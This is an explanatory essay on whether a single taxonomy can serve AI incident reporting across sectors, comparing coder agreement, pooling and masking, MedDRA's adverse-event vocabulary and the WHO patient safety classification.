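# Whether a single taxonomy can serve AI incident reporting in every sector

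## What an incident taxonomy does and what a single one would have to do

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, such as when a diagnostic program misses a tumour or a driving system fails to brake. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An incident taxonomy is a set of defined categories, usually arranged in levels, for sorting reports of these events. Medicine, aviation and cybersecurity have used shared taxonomies for decades, and several organizations now want one for AI.

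Choosing between a single taxonomy and separate ones is harder for AI than it was for drugs or aircraft, because the same general-purpose model can be used in a hospital's record system, a bank's fraud desk and a car's voice assistant. Those sectors have separate regulators and different terms for what goes wrong. A single taxonomy might help people notice that the same fault occurs in all of them. It might also put different failures under one heading, so that nobody can tell what to fix. Which of these happens depends largely on what people mean by "taxonomy" and what they want the reports for.

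*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus definition of "incident" as of July 2025, and its own working definition includes near misses. The EU's AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reads as covering mainly harm that has already happened. Databases that follow these two definitions will contain different events even before anyone classifies them.

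### From event to record

*WHO Draft Guidelines for Adverse Event Reporting and Learning Systems* (Leape and Abookire, 2005), a World Health Organization manual, explains the purpose of reporting through an accident in an intensive care unit. Somebody connects an oxygen tube to a patient's intravenous line, and air enters the bloodstream. The hospital investigates and finds that the connectors are similar, that someone had left the oxygen tube disconnected after an earlier treatment, and that the lights were dim. On its own, the hospital might tell staff to label all tubing, which Leape and Abookire consider a weak and cumbersome remedy.

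Suppose the hospital also sends a report to a national body. The report has boxes to tick and a free-text account, the narrative. A coder reads the report and files it under "tubing mix-up", which records the accident in one ward as an example of a type of accident. Once the database holds enough examples, the problem can be fixed in the factory rather than the ward, by making connectors that do not fit each other.

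A coded record can lead to an alert, an investigation or a count. These need very different amounts of coding, and alerts need the least. At the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American organisation, a small group of pharmacists read every incoming report and sent hospitals a bulletin every two weeks. Their system was one of the first to warn of deaths from accidental injections of concentrated potassium chloride. A handful of reports can be enough for an alert, and the taxonomy hardly matters as long as the same few experts read everything. With AI incidents spread over many sectors, no such group exists, so codes have to help bring similar reports together.

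The code helps investigators decide how to divide their limited effort among incidents. The US Veterans Health Administration sets priorities by scoring each event on a grid of severity and probability, from 1 for a minor event that is very unlikely to recur to 16 for a catastrophic event that happens frequently.

Counts look like the simplest product of a taxonomy, but they are the easiest to misread because they measure reports rather than incidents. WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) cites studies in which reporting systems detected only 7 to 15% of adverse events. If reports double, harm may have doubled, or staff may have become less afraid to report it. Comparisons between sectors are even less reliable, since a hospital and a software company may report quite different shares of their incidents, and no taxonomy can correct for that.

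### Four things that share a name

People use "taxonomy" for at least four different tools, and a case helps distinguish them. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of chips as a firearm, and armed police handcuffed the student. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded this event and 1,330 other publicly reported incidents involving children.

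An identifier is a unique name for one event or flaw. It would let a database group five newspaper stories about the Baltimore student as one incident, but it doesn't show what kind of incident it was. Sectors can share identifiers without agreeing on anything else.

A report form is the list of fields a reporter fills in: date, place, system, people affected, narrative. Some fields take codes and others take free text. Two regulators could use the same form and still sort the answers in incompatible ways.

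An outcome code is a category for what happened or who suffered harm. Jiao and colleagues coded the Baltimore case as "loss of rights and freedoms", under the heading of autonomy, because the student lost liberty but was not physically injured.

A cause code classifies why an incident happened. The same researchers coded this one as a "general robustness and reliability failure", meaning that the detector made an error. They also noted that no human had to confirm the detection before the armed response, but their scheme counts only one primary failure per incident, so the missing check does not appear in the totals. By their own account, the model error was ordinary, and the procedure around it made the incident severe. Someone who saw only the cause codes would send this case to the engineers, although the easier fix was probably a rule for the school.

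These distinctions matter because agreement on one tool does not carry over to the others. An argument for "a shared taxonomy" can cite both the OECD common framework, which is one report form for all sectors, and the AI Incident Database, which applies several taxonomies to one collection. Sidhu and colleagues observe that rival taxonomies can coexist, since one may sort by harm and another by technical failure, whereas rival definitions of an incident cause friction because a definition fixes legal duties and somebody must eventually reconcile the competing versions.

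### What the reports are for

Leape and Abookire's rule of thumb is that the plan for analysis should determine the classification, never the other way round. Designers of AI schemes could well adopt this rule, but to apply it they need to know what a reporting system is for. Wei and Heim reviewed the literature on incident reporting in nine American safety-critical industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and rail, and identified seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ.

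| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or accountability for harm |
| Actors who submit and receive reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| Level of risk materialization | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential or anonymous |
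| Action after the report | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action |

The levels of risk materialization start with a hazard, which is a condition in the system that enables harm, such as a dangerous capability in a model. The hazard becomes a hazardous situation when a company releases the model to the public. Near misses and harm events come next, and only these two levels are events. A scheme with codes only for harm has no code for the hazards that testers find before release.

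The policy goal influences most of the other choices. Wei and Heim say the two main goals are learning and accountability, and that few systems pursue both because they require conflicting designs. An engineer who can report a mistake confidentially will often do so, but has a reason to keep quiet if the report goes to an agency that can fine the company. WHO's longer list of functions also includes issuing alerts and gauging risk. Together, these give four purposes that a taxonomy may have to serve: alerting, learning, accountability and statistics.

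A record used for alerting must quickly identify the product and its version and describe roughly what went wrong. A wrong code matters little if a person reads the report the same day. A record used for learning must include causes and circumstances, which reporters often do not know when they first report. Most authorities therefore want a narrative as well, according to Leape and Abookire, although free text takes more resources to analyse than fixed choices.

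Accountability requires a sharp threshold for reporting and a party who must report. Wei and Heim describe a loose threshold in some American states, which exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting breaches. Companies then left out breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Statistics require categories that do not overlap and that stay the same from year to year, while an investigator of new failures would like more or less the opposite.

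So a single scheme has to satisfy four sets of users or disappoint some of them. Not having one also causes problems. Wei and Heim count 22 US federal agencies with at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements between them, some of which duplicate each other, and this makes the data hard to combine.

### Whether coders agree

If two people give the same report different codes, totals depend on who was at the desk. Inter-rater agreement is how often independent coders assign the same code to the same report. The raw percentage is misleading, because coders who guessed would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

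kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders agree on 70 of 100 reports, with only two codes to choose from. If each coder uses each code half the time, we would expect them to agree on 50 reports by chance, 25 for each code. They agreed on 20 more out of a possible 50, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.4.

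The correction for chance is larger for rare codes, so a high percentage of agreement means least for the rare and alarming categories. Suppose one coder marks 2 reports in 100 as "sabotage" and the other marks 3, with one report in common. They agree on 97 reports, but they would agree on about 95 by chance because both leave nearly everything unmarked. Kappa is therefore 0.39, slightly below that of the pair who agreed on only 70.

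Published figures for AI incidents suggest that causes are slightly harder to code consistently than outcomes. Jiao and colleagues measured coder agreement on 150 of their incidents with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, and got 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes. By Krippendorff's convention, firm conclusions need more than 0.80, and values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones. The cause codes are at the bottom of the tentative range, and the researchers treat every finding that rests on them as provisional. Their coders had the most trouble telling improper use from malicious use, and a breach of a setting's norms from a breach of governance rules.

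Cause codes can be applied much more consistently within a narrow field. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers 156 incidents in services that run trained models for their users. Engineers sorted these into four root causes (infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine, operations), and a second labelling of 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.00. The comparison with the child-safety study is imperfect, because the engineers had a rulebook with four categories and incidents from a single kind of service, while Jiao and colleagues drew most of their cases from a monitor of press reports. But a sector scheme differs from a general one in the same ways, and these differences favour the sector scheme.

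Language models may do much of this coding. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model marked which job tasks were involved in 100 incidents, and its labels agreed with two researchers' labels with a kappa of 0.76. Kappa rose to 0.97 after the researchers changed the prompt to require that both the task and the sector fit the description. They measured the improvement on the same 100 incidents, so 0.97 probably overstates the method's reliability. A job task is also easier to find in a news story than a cause. Still, the improvement is slight evidence for including the sector.

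Making the categories very broad is also an easy way to get a high kappa. Coders who can choose only between "wrong output" and "no output" will seldom disagree, but they will learn little about the incidents.

### Pooling and masking

A single scheme could help detect faults that separate schemes miss. In a hypothetical case, an update to a widely used language model makes it sometimes drop the word "not" when summarizing long documents. Hospitals, banks, courts, insurers and airlines all use the model. Each sector's regulator receives four reports of the fault but opens an investigation only when it has ten, so none of them investigates. An office that received all the reports would have twenty, twice the threshold.

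The gain depends on the office being able to tell that the twenty reports belong together, and a hospital may well have filed its four under "documentation error" while the bank chose "compliance breach". A shared code would solve this. So would a field on the report form for the underlying model and its version, because a search on that field finds all twenty reports even if the five sectors keep five taxonomies. Part of the argument for a single taxonomy is therefore an argument for adding this field. The pooled office also receives unrelated reports from all five sectors, so if it keeps the threshold at ten, it will open more investigations that lead nowhere.

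The same pooling can do damage. Suppose 100 hospital reports and 100 vehicle reports all have the code "wrong output". Of the hospital reports, 80 follow the purchase of new scanners whose images differ from the model's training images. Of the vehicle reports, 80 involve low sun dazzling a camera. The hospitals need to retest the model whenever they change scanners, while the cars need another kind of sensor or a limit on when they may drive themselves. The pooled table combines all 200 reports in one row, and the obvious lesson, that models should be more accurate, helps neither sector.

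This problem gets worse over time. If the hospitals start retesting and their reports fall to 60, while more cars take to the road and theirs rise to 140, the row will still show 200. Adding a column for the sector would show both trends with almost no extra work, but it would still leave out causes such as the scanners and the sun. To capture those, somebody has to record causes or read the narratives. Kappa would not reveal any of this, because the coders can all agree that the 200 outputs were wrong.

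Leape and Abookire report that medical schemes which sort by type of event work best inside a specialised field, such as medication errors or mismatched transfusions. WHO reproduces a comparison by the safety researcher Carl Macrae, in which other industries use pragmatic taxonomies for basic analysis and for finding old reports, whereas health care expects its taxonomies to explain complicated realities. A single scheme for all sectors is much easier to defend if its codes only have to lead investigators to the right files.

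### Three positions and four tests

The first position is that every sector should use one scheme, so that anyone can compare any two incidents. *AI Incidents*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), comes nearest to this position. It calls for reporting that is "consistent and interoperable globally", though interoperable systems could also keep their own codes and link them by a crosswalk, a table that maps one scheme onto another. The second position is to keep several schemes side by side, each for its own question, which Sidhu and colleagues think a repository can do effectively. The third is to combine a common core of a few fields that every sector fills in the same way with sector extensions, which are codes that only hospitals or only carmakers use. A reporting template of standard components from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University,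 could serve as the core.

Four tests help to choose between these positions, and they apply to every case below.

- Do coders agree? The best evidence is a kappa or alpha from real reports, with separate figures for outcomes and causes.
- Does pooling reveal anything? A large database is not enough. Somebody should have found a hazard because reports from different places lay side by side. In 2005 Leape and Abookire knew of no study showing that any patient-safety taxonomy had led to significant improvements in safety, so this is a demanding test.
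- Are causes kept? A person with only the coded record should be able to tell the new scanner from the low sun, or at least get from the code to a narrative that does.
- Does the scheme survive new technology? Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Constant revision avoids that, but then this year's counts no longer compare with last year's.

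## MedDRA: one vocabulary for harm from medicines

The Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, or MedDRA, is the vocabulary that drug companies and regulators use to record suspected side effects. The same terms apply to products as different as cancer drugs, vaccines and contraceptives. MedDRA is therefore a very large-scale example of something close to the single taxonomy that some people now want for AI incidents.

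Companies used to choose between several dictionaries for coding adverse events, including COSTART and the World Health Organization's WHO-ART, and they often altered a dictionary for a single trial. According to *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche, 2012), industry and regulators developed MedDRA in 1994, at first to standardize electronic submissions. By the time of that review, companies had to use MedDRA when they applied for approval in the European Union or Japan.

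The International Council for Harmonisation, which sets technical rules for medicines, owns MedDRA, and a separate maintenance organization keeps it up to date. O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, who work for that organization, describe the process in *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (2025). A new English version comes out every 1 March and 1 September, and translations follow two weeks later. Regulators use it for free, while companies pay according to their turnover. Users cannot add or move terms themselves, but they can request changes, which the organization's medical officers review.

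This routine was too slow for COVID-19. The version of 1 March 2020 had no terms for the disease, so the organization put out an extra release in April with 68 new ones, and some national authorities were late in adopting it. Ordinary updates also cause trouble because they move existing terms within the hierarchy. Schroll and colleagues cite a test by Tonéatti and colleagues in which 38 of 436 terms (9%) moved between versions 5.0 and 6.1. Counts can therefore change between versions even when nothing has changed for patients.

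### From a patient's words to a code

MedDRA has five levels. Coders work at the bottom, with lowest level terms, and analysts mostly count one level up, with preferred terms. The example in this table, "queasy", comes from Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?*

| Level | Example | Number of terms |
|---|---|---|
| System organ class | Gastrointestinal disorders | 27 |
| High level group term | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms | 337 |
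| High level term | Nausea and vomiting symptoms | 1,737 |
| Preferred term | Nausea | 24,289 |
| Lowest level term | Queasy | 81,719 |

The number of lowest level terms is for the March 2026 version and comes from *MedDRA & WHODrug* (2025), a guide that the consultancy IntuitionLabs updated in September 2026. The slightly older figures for the three levels above come from *Placebo-Related Adverse Events in Rheumatoid Arthritis*.

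A preferred term stands for one medical concept. Most lowest level terms are synonyms or variants of the preferred term above them, but some are more specific. For example, "bilateral otitis externa", an inflammation of both outer ears, falls under the preferred term "otitis externa" (Sharma, 2021, *Introduction to MedDRA*). Each preferred term has one primary organ class, so that summary tables count it only once, but it may also have secondary classes. Influenza is classed primarily as an infection and secondarily as a respiratory disorder.

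*Validating a Framework for Coding Patient-Reported Health Information to the Medical Dictionary* (Brajovic, Blaser and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example of how a patient's complaint is coded. A member of PatientsLikeMe, a website where patients track their health, wrote about stumbling, falling and tripping, thinking very slowly and losing memory. The site's staff chose the lowest level terms "memory disturbance", "slowed thinking" and "muscular incoordination". MedDRA groups these under the preferred terms "memory impairment", "bradyphrenia" (the medical word for slow thinking) and "coordination abnormal".

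A reviewer from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then noticed that the falls were missing. Falls matter for safety, and a database search for them would not have found this patient. The reviewer also noted that MedDRA has exact terms for stumbling and tripping, both under "gait disturbance". The staff added the missing information. So one sentence from a patient can become four or five coded events, and the choice of terms determines which later searches will find the report.

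Searching is also difficult because related terms can be in different organ classes. Schroll and colleagues found "hepatic function abnormal" under disorders of the liver and "liver function test abnormal" under investigations, though both can describe the same patient. Standardised MedDRA Queries address this by grouping preferred terms, from any organ class, that experts consider relevant to one condition. These can include symptoms, diagnoses and laboratory results. Users can often choose between a narrow list, which misses some cases, and a broad one, which brings in irrelevant ones. Version 25.1 had 110 queries, according to LIMSWiki.

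### What analysts can do with shared terms

According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Coding adverse event information*, MedDRA codes make it possible to search reports and to calculate disproportionality, which means checking whether a reaction turns up unusually often among the reports for one drug. Analysts rarely know how many people took a drug, so they cannot work out a risk from reports alone. Instead they compare the drug's reports with those for other drugs, using the proportional reporting ratio:

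proportional reporting ratio = (share of the drug's reports that name the reaction) / (share of other drugs' reports that name it)

Suppose a database holds 200 reports for a new drug, 12 of which mention excessive sleepiness, and 20,000 reports for other drugs, 300 of which mention it. Excessive sleepiness then appears in 6% of the new drug's reports and 1.5% of the others, a ratio of 4. This is a reason to read the 12 narratives, but it does not show that the drug is four times as dangerous, since a newspaper story about sleepy patients could also produce extra reports.

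If coders instead split the 12 reports evenly among six near-synonymous terms, and split the 300 comparison reports the same way, each term has two reports and 50 comparison reports. The ratio for each term is still 4, because 2/200 divided by 50/20,000 is 4. But analysts usually ignore any drug-reaction pair with fewer than three reports, so they would drop all six terms and read none of the reports.

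The last column of the next table shows why there is a minimum. With two reports, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from just under 1 to over 16, and a ratio of 1 would mean nothing unusual. The row for the opposite mistake assumes that a fifth of all reports, for the new drug and for the others, name some other complaint in the same organ class, such as headache, and that no report names two complaints.

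| What analysts count | New drug | Other drugs | Ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the six terms | 2 of 200 | 50 of 20,000 | 4 | 0.98 to 16.3 |
| All six terms together | 12 of 200 | 300 of 20,000 | 4 | 2.3 to 7.0 |
| The whole organ class | 52 of 200 | 4,300 of 20,000 | 1.2 | 0.96 to 1.5 |

The signal is clear only in the middle row. Finer categories contain too few reports, and broader ones obscure the signal because they combine reports of sleepiness with reports of headache. A shared vocabulary is useful here mainly because analysts can regroup its terms, but they have to know which grouping suits the question.

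Uneven coding can also create a signal. If the new drug's manufacturer always codes sleepiness as "somnolence" while everyone else spreads it over the six terms, the ratio for "somnolence" is 12/200 divided by 50/20,000, or 24, and five-sixths of that comes from coding habits.

Medicine has some evidence that pooling has revealed a hazard, which was the second test in the previous section. O'Hare and colleagues report that safety researchers used the standardised query for embolic and thrombotic events to find and assess cases of a clotting disorder after certain COVID-19 vaccines. IntuitionLabs describes a case that depended largely on product codes. Analysts used WHODrug, a separate dictionary that links brands to ingredients, to search for every product containing desogestrel, a contraceptive hormone, and found a cluster of reports of panic attacks. A field for the underlying model would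 similarly let analysts group AI incident reports across products.

### How finely to divide

MedDRA divides side effects much more finely than its predecessors did. Schroll and colleagues report that E. G. Brown matched 315 WHO-ART terms to 943 MedDRA preferred terms in 2002, and that a coder could put insomnia under any of 11 preferred terms. In 1997, Brown, Brown and Moulvad coded the same trial in both MedDRA and COSTART. MedDRA had an exact or acceptable match for 90% of the investigators' descriptions, compared with 62% for COSTART, which is not very surprising because MedDRA had absorbed all of COSTART. But the coders used 267 different MedDRA codes, compared with 169 COSTART codes, and the list of the ten most common side effects changed substantially.

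Schroll and colleagues conclude that MedDRA describes individual events better but has made harms more difficult to detect statistically. They think this may partly explain why trials miss important side effects before approval. That explanation is speculative, because their review includes no comparison of how many known harms trials would have detected with the old and new dictionaries.

The obvious remedy is to count at a higher level. In *Influence of the MedDRA registered hierarchy on pharmacovigilance data mining results*, Pearson, Hauben and colleagues (2009) compared three data-mining algorithms on preferred terms and on other groupings. Higher levels have their own drawbacks. A total for "gastrointestinal events" combines nausea with bleeding ulcers. High level terms stay within one organ class, and *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for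 Regulatory Activities Terms* points out that this does not suit a condition such as anaphylactic shock, which affects several organs at once. The hierarchy did not quite suit even one specialty, since researchers on an HIV trial, again cited by Schroll and colleagues, had to change the primary organ class of 23% of events to fit the trial's purpose.

Many analysts therefore build their own groups of terms. *Exploitation of semantic methods to cluster pharmacovigilance terms* calls grouping "often necessary" for detecting signals, and *Comparative Analysis of L-Carnitine and Coenzyme Q10 Adverse Reaction Reports* reports sorting preferred terms by hand into composite categories before any analysis. CIOMS (2025), an international council of medical science organizations, passes on similar advice that companies should list sedation, somnolence and drowsiness as one reaction on product labels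 if they represent the same phenomenon. Such groups bring back some of the variation that a standard was meant to remove, because two analysts may compile different lists. Software could help reduce this variation. *Automated Generation of Custom MedDRA Queries Using SafeTerm Medical Map* (2025) describes a program that scores preferred terms by their similarity to a given concept and always produces the same list for the same concept. The paper tests the program against 104 of the FDA's own queries.

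A good query cannot restore detail that coders left out. *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* looked at reports for five drugs that can scar or inflame the lungs. Depending on the drug, only 34.5% to 41.8% of the codes within the standardised query for this disease named it explicitly. Many of the rest were vague, such as "pulmonary toxicity", and the study recommends going back to the reports' narratives.

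### Whether coders choose the same terms

Schroll and colleagues screened 520 studies and found only one that compared how different coders classified the same events. Tonéatti and colleagues gave 260 descriptions of events from a clinical trial to two experienced coders who were using MedDRA for the first time. The coders chose different preferred terms for 12% of the events and differed on about 5% at a higher level of the hierarchy. With thousands of terms available, two coders would seldom agree by chance, so kappa would probably be only a little below 0.88. That is much better than the 0.67 that Jiao and colleagues obtained for causes of AI incidents, but it comes from only one pair of coders. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, and when the team went on to code 1,640 events, about 10% of the codes were inaccurate.

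Later studies give figures from 36% to 97%, depending on how hard the researchers made the task. Brajovic and colleagues got the highest figure, with the FDA's reviewer accepting 3,140 of the 3,234 codes that PatientsLikeMe had assigned. But the reviewer could see each code before judging it, and accepting a reasonable code is easier than arriving at the same one independently.

Chan, Small and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Different Data Standards to Document Adverse Drug Event Symptoms*, had two research assistants independently code 673 drug events from Canadian hospitals, with up to four terms per event. With MedDRA, their first terms matched in 59% of cases, and they had at least one term in common in every case. With ICD-11, WHO's general classification of diseases, the figures were 43% and 87%. The second measure is the relevant one for someone who only wants to find reports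 again, and MedDRA does very well on it, but 59% is poor for someone who counts events by their main code.

The lowest figure comes from *Strategies and Challenges in Coding Ambiguous Information Using MedDRA* (Garmann, Samdal and colleagues, 2025). The researchers picked 11 descriptions from the Norwegian registry, nearly all because they were ambiguous, and sent them to the country's public-sector coders. The 26 who responded gave 286 answers, of which only 103 (36%) matched the standard the researchers had agreed on with a MedDRA trainer. One patient had written of "water in the body", with swelling on the cheek, around the eyes and in the hands. The group had rated this task as easy, but only nine coders included all three terms in the standard.

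Most of the differences were small. The coders replaced a standard term with another one 152 times, and in 100 of these cases the replacement belonged to the same high level term. Only 16 replacements were in a different organ class. Analysts can therefore avoid many of these disagreements by counting at a level above the preferred term, but they lose detail. For example, "abdominal pain upper" and "abdominal pain lower" share a high level term but can be symptoms of different conditions.

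The standard was not always right either. For a patient with "low metabolism", the standard term was "hypometabolism", which none of the 26 coders chose. Twenty chose "hypothyroidism", because the Norwegian phrase means an underactive thyroid. Their term probably described the patient better, and a common AI vocabulary could easily cause the same problem when sectors use the same word differently.

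Automated coding could make the choice of terms more uniform. IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug makers, reports that AI coding tools match expert human coders 96% of the time and save about 69 hours per 1,000 terms. It also says that ambiguous descriptions still need a person. If everyone used the same tool, the new drug's reports and the comparison reports would be split among terms in the same way, and coding habits could not produce a ratio of 24 like the one above. But a systematic mistake would then affect every report, and comparing two coders would no longer expose it.

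### What MedDRA leaves out

MedDRA mainly describes what happened to the patient. Whether the drug caused it is a separate judgment. The Norwegian regulator, NoMA, keeps the role that the reporting health worker gave each drug, according to its *Frequently asked questions (FAQ) electronic transmission of individual case safety reports (ICSRs)*. If NoMA's staff suspect another drug, they add a causality assessment without changing the original entry.

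Assessors often use the Naranjo scale, which has ten questions about things like timing and other possible causes. The total score rates the link between drug and harm as doubtful, possible, probable or definite. These judgments seem harder to reproduce than MedDRA terms. In *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, a language model and human experts agreed on 56.7% of them, and agreed least about alternative causes. The disagreement reflects the model, which was tiny by current standards, as much as the scale. Even a "definite" score doesn't show why the drug did harm, which could be a wrong dose, a bad batch or an interaction with another medicine.

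In practice, coders find it difficult to keep judgements about cause out of their coding. Garmann and colleagues asked some of them about a patient who had a brain haemorrhage after a fall, where the report did not make clear whether the patient had hit their head. Some would have coded a head injury if the suspected drug was one that makes people dizzy, since the drug might then have caused the fall. Others insisted that the drug should make no difference. MedDRA's training material supports the second view, but in Norway the same people often both code reports and assess whether the drug caused the harm.

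Leaving out causes is a problem when an event's seriousness depends on intention. Under MedDRA's guidance, as Schroll and colleagues describe it, coders record a cut wrist as "self inflicted laceration" unless the report clearly states that the purpose was suicide. This keeps coders from guessing but makes suicide attempts harder to find. In a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, the company coded suicidal tendencies as "emotional lability", among other terms, and the first publication called the drug well tolerated. Schroll and colleagues think this was deliberate. For duloxetine, another antidepressant, *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070* cites work by Maund and colleagues, who trusted the narratives over the coded tables when the two suggested different numbers of suicide-related events in nine trials.

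MedDRA has some terms for what people did wrong, such as giving the wrong dose, and these seem to work less well. *Quality of MedDRA Coding in a Sample of COVID-19 Vaccine Medication Error* (Kralova, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) examined these terms. According to Garmann and colleagues, half of the 1,500 reported descriptions had codes that were too unspecific or split one error between several terms. These terms are the closest MedDRA comes to coding causes, so the result supports the idea that the dictionary works across specialties partly because it avoids causes.

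It also helps that every patient has the same kind of body. A vaccine and a heart drug work in different ways, but both can cause a rash that a doctor in either field will recognize. O'Hare and colleagues note that MedDRA can even serve for food and cosmetics, which have different manufacturers and rules. Its scope excludes animal toxicology, however, and veterinary medicines have their own dictionary, VeDDRA, with a similar hierarchy. EMA's *Combined VeDDRA list of clinical terms for reporting suspected adverse events* (2026) covers reactions in animals and in people who come into contact with the medicines, and it marks each lowest level term as animal, human or common to both.

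AI incidents cause more kinds of harm than MedDRA covers. If a self-driving car breaks someone's leg, MedDRA already has a term for the fracture, and a hospital could use the same term after an error by a surgical robot. It has no term for a wrongly refused loan or a wrongful arrest. A common list of AI harms would need several such vocabularies, and probably only the one for physical injury could be borrowed ready-made. Causes would be even harder to classify. Assessors of drug reactions in every specialty start by asking whether a particular substance harmed a particular patient, whereas investigators of an AI incident may have to choose between the training data, the model, the surrounding software and the person who relied on the output.

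Law and money may also explain why MedDRA is so widely used. Companies have to use it in major markets, and their fees help pay the permanent staff who maintain it. A less suitable dictionary with the same backing might have spread just as widely, so MedDRA's wide adoption is weak evidence that a single vocabulary is the best way to detect harm.

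## The WHO patient safety classification and its reduction to a minimal model

MedDRA covers harm from medicines but mostly leaves out its causes. The World Health Organization set out to build a single international scheme covering everything that can go wrong in health care and why. It published a framework for this International Classification for Patient Safety (ICPS) in 2009 but never completed the classification. In 2015 the experts it consulted recommended a form with only eight or ten fields.

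WHO's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009) defines an incident as any event or circumstance that harmed a patient unnecessarily or could have done so. If a nurse connects a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line but notices before the transfusion starts, that is a near miss. If the patient receives the blood and it happens to be compatible, it is a no-harm incident, and if the patient dies, it is a harmful incident. The definition also includes "reportable circumstances" in which nothing went wrong, such as an intensive care unit being badly understaffed for a whole shift.

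### The ten classes

Two of the framework's ten classes identify the incident. "Incident type" has 13 main categories, including medication, medical equipment and patient accidents. "Patient outcomes" includes a five-step scale of harm from none to death. Four more give the background: patient characteristics, incident characteristics (where and when it happened, and who reported it), contributing factors, and organizational outcomes such as bad publicity.

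The other four classes deal with how people notice and respond to an incident. If a breathing tube comes loose, the alarm belongs under detection, and reconnecting the tube in time is a mitigating factor. An apology to a patient who came to harm is an ameliorating action, while regular equipment audits come under actions taken to reduce risk.

Contributing factors are supposed to come before the incident, but the same event can be classified as a contributing factor or as the incident itself. WHO gives the example of a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, who slips at night on the way to the bathroom. If the patient is unhurt, the incident type is "patient accident – fall". If staff find the patient unresponsive on the floor the next morning, the type is likely to be "clinical management", and the fall becomes a contributing factor. A search of the incident types for falls would then find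 the harmless fall but miss the serious one.

A drafting group of specialists in safety, classification, law, medicine and patient advocacy spent three years on the framework. They started from existing schemes, and some members had ties to those schemes, as Sherman, Castro and colleagues disclose in *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety*. The group then ran a Delphi survey, which questions experts in successive rounds. A companion paper with the same main title reports that 253 experts answered the first round and 30% of them answered the second. In the first round, 14% thought a class was missing, though most of them actually wanted more concepts within the existing classes.

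The experts broadly accepted the framework's outline, but much of the detail was unfinished. The group had fully defined only 48 key concepts out of about 600. Sherman and colleagues also doubted that countries would adopt the framework widely, because changing an existing reporting system is expensive.

### How it worked on real reports

Denmark tested the incident types before finalizing its own version. *Validating the Danish adaptation of the World Health Organization's International Classification* (Mikkelsen, Thommesen and Andersen, 2013) describes the test, in which 33 hospital safety managers coded 58 real reports. The managers had a short user guide but no training, and they could assign each report any number of the 29 types and subtypes. The average kappa per report was 0.51, but agreement on individual types varied widely.

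| Incident type | Kappa | Reports in which at least one manager chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 1.00 | 3% |
| Fall | 0.94 | 7% |
| Medication | 0.83 | 26% |
| Medical equipment | 0.66 | 29% |
| Handovers and referrals | 0.33 | 69% |
| Resources and organization | 0.31 | 97% |
| Professional communication and documentation | 0.27 | 90% |

The managers agreed on events that anyone present could have seen, but much less on communication and organization, which are close to being causes. The low kappa for "resources and organization" is better evidence against that type than its appearance in nearly every report, which is the reason Mikkelsen and colleagues give for calling it useless. About 28 managers coded each report, so if each had ticked a type at random 5% of the time, at least one would have ticked it in about three-quarters of the reports. Denmark later divided "resources and organization"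 into more specific subtypes.

Short reports also caused disagreement. One contained little more than a note that nobody had ordered a control chest X-ray, and the managers gave it 11 different types. The researchers thought only four of these were justified. Agreement rose by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words in a report.

*A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* reports a higher kappa, 0.73, between two researchers who applied the ICPS types to incident reports, complaints and reviews of deaths. Their task was easier because only the main category of each report counted and they had already discussed 300 reports together. Every incident fit one of the 13 types, so the list was at least broad enough.

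Neither of these figures covers contributing factors, which Denmark had made optional. McElroy, Woods and colleagues (2016) tried to code them in *Applying the WHO conceptual framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety*. They asked staff at an American hospital about safety problems during liver and kidney transplants and analysed 320 responses. In the first round of coding, two doctors agreed on 93% of the incidents but only 26% of the contributing factors. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, which should, if anything, have been higher for contributing factors, because there were only six main groups of them and 13 main incident types.

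The researchers noticed that coders were assuming causes from their own clinical experience, so they decided to code a cause only if the response stated it. Incidents were also hard to code. Six people who tried the team's codebook agreed 53% of the time at first and 76% after another revision.

Some events did not fit the classification well. A delay could be the incident, its cause or its outcome, as when a surgeon arrived late and the safety check was rushed as a result. McElroy and colleagues coded delays as incidents so that they could count them. They found no code for blood vessels used as grafts, so they put these under "blood/blood products".

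Outside hospitals, the framework had no obvious place for harm to people other than patients. *Examining markers of safety in homecare* classifies the declining health of family caregivers under "patient outcomes". AI incidents would often raise the same problem, because the person harmed, like the Baltimore student, may never have used the system.

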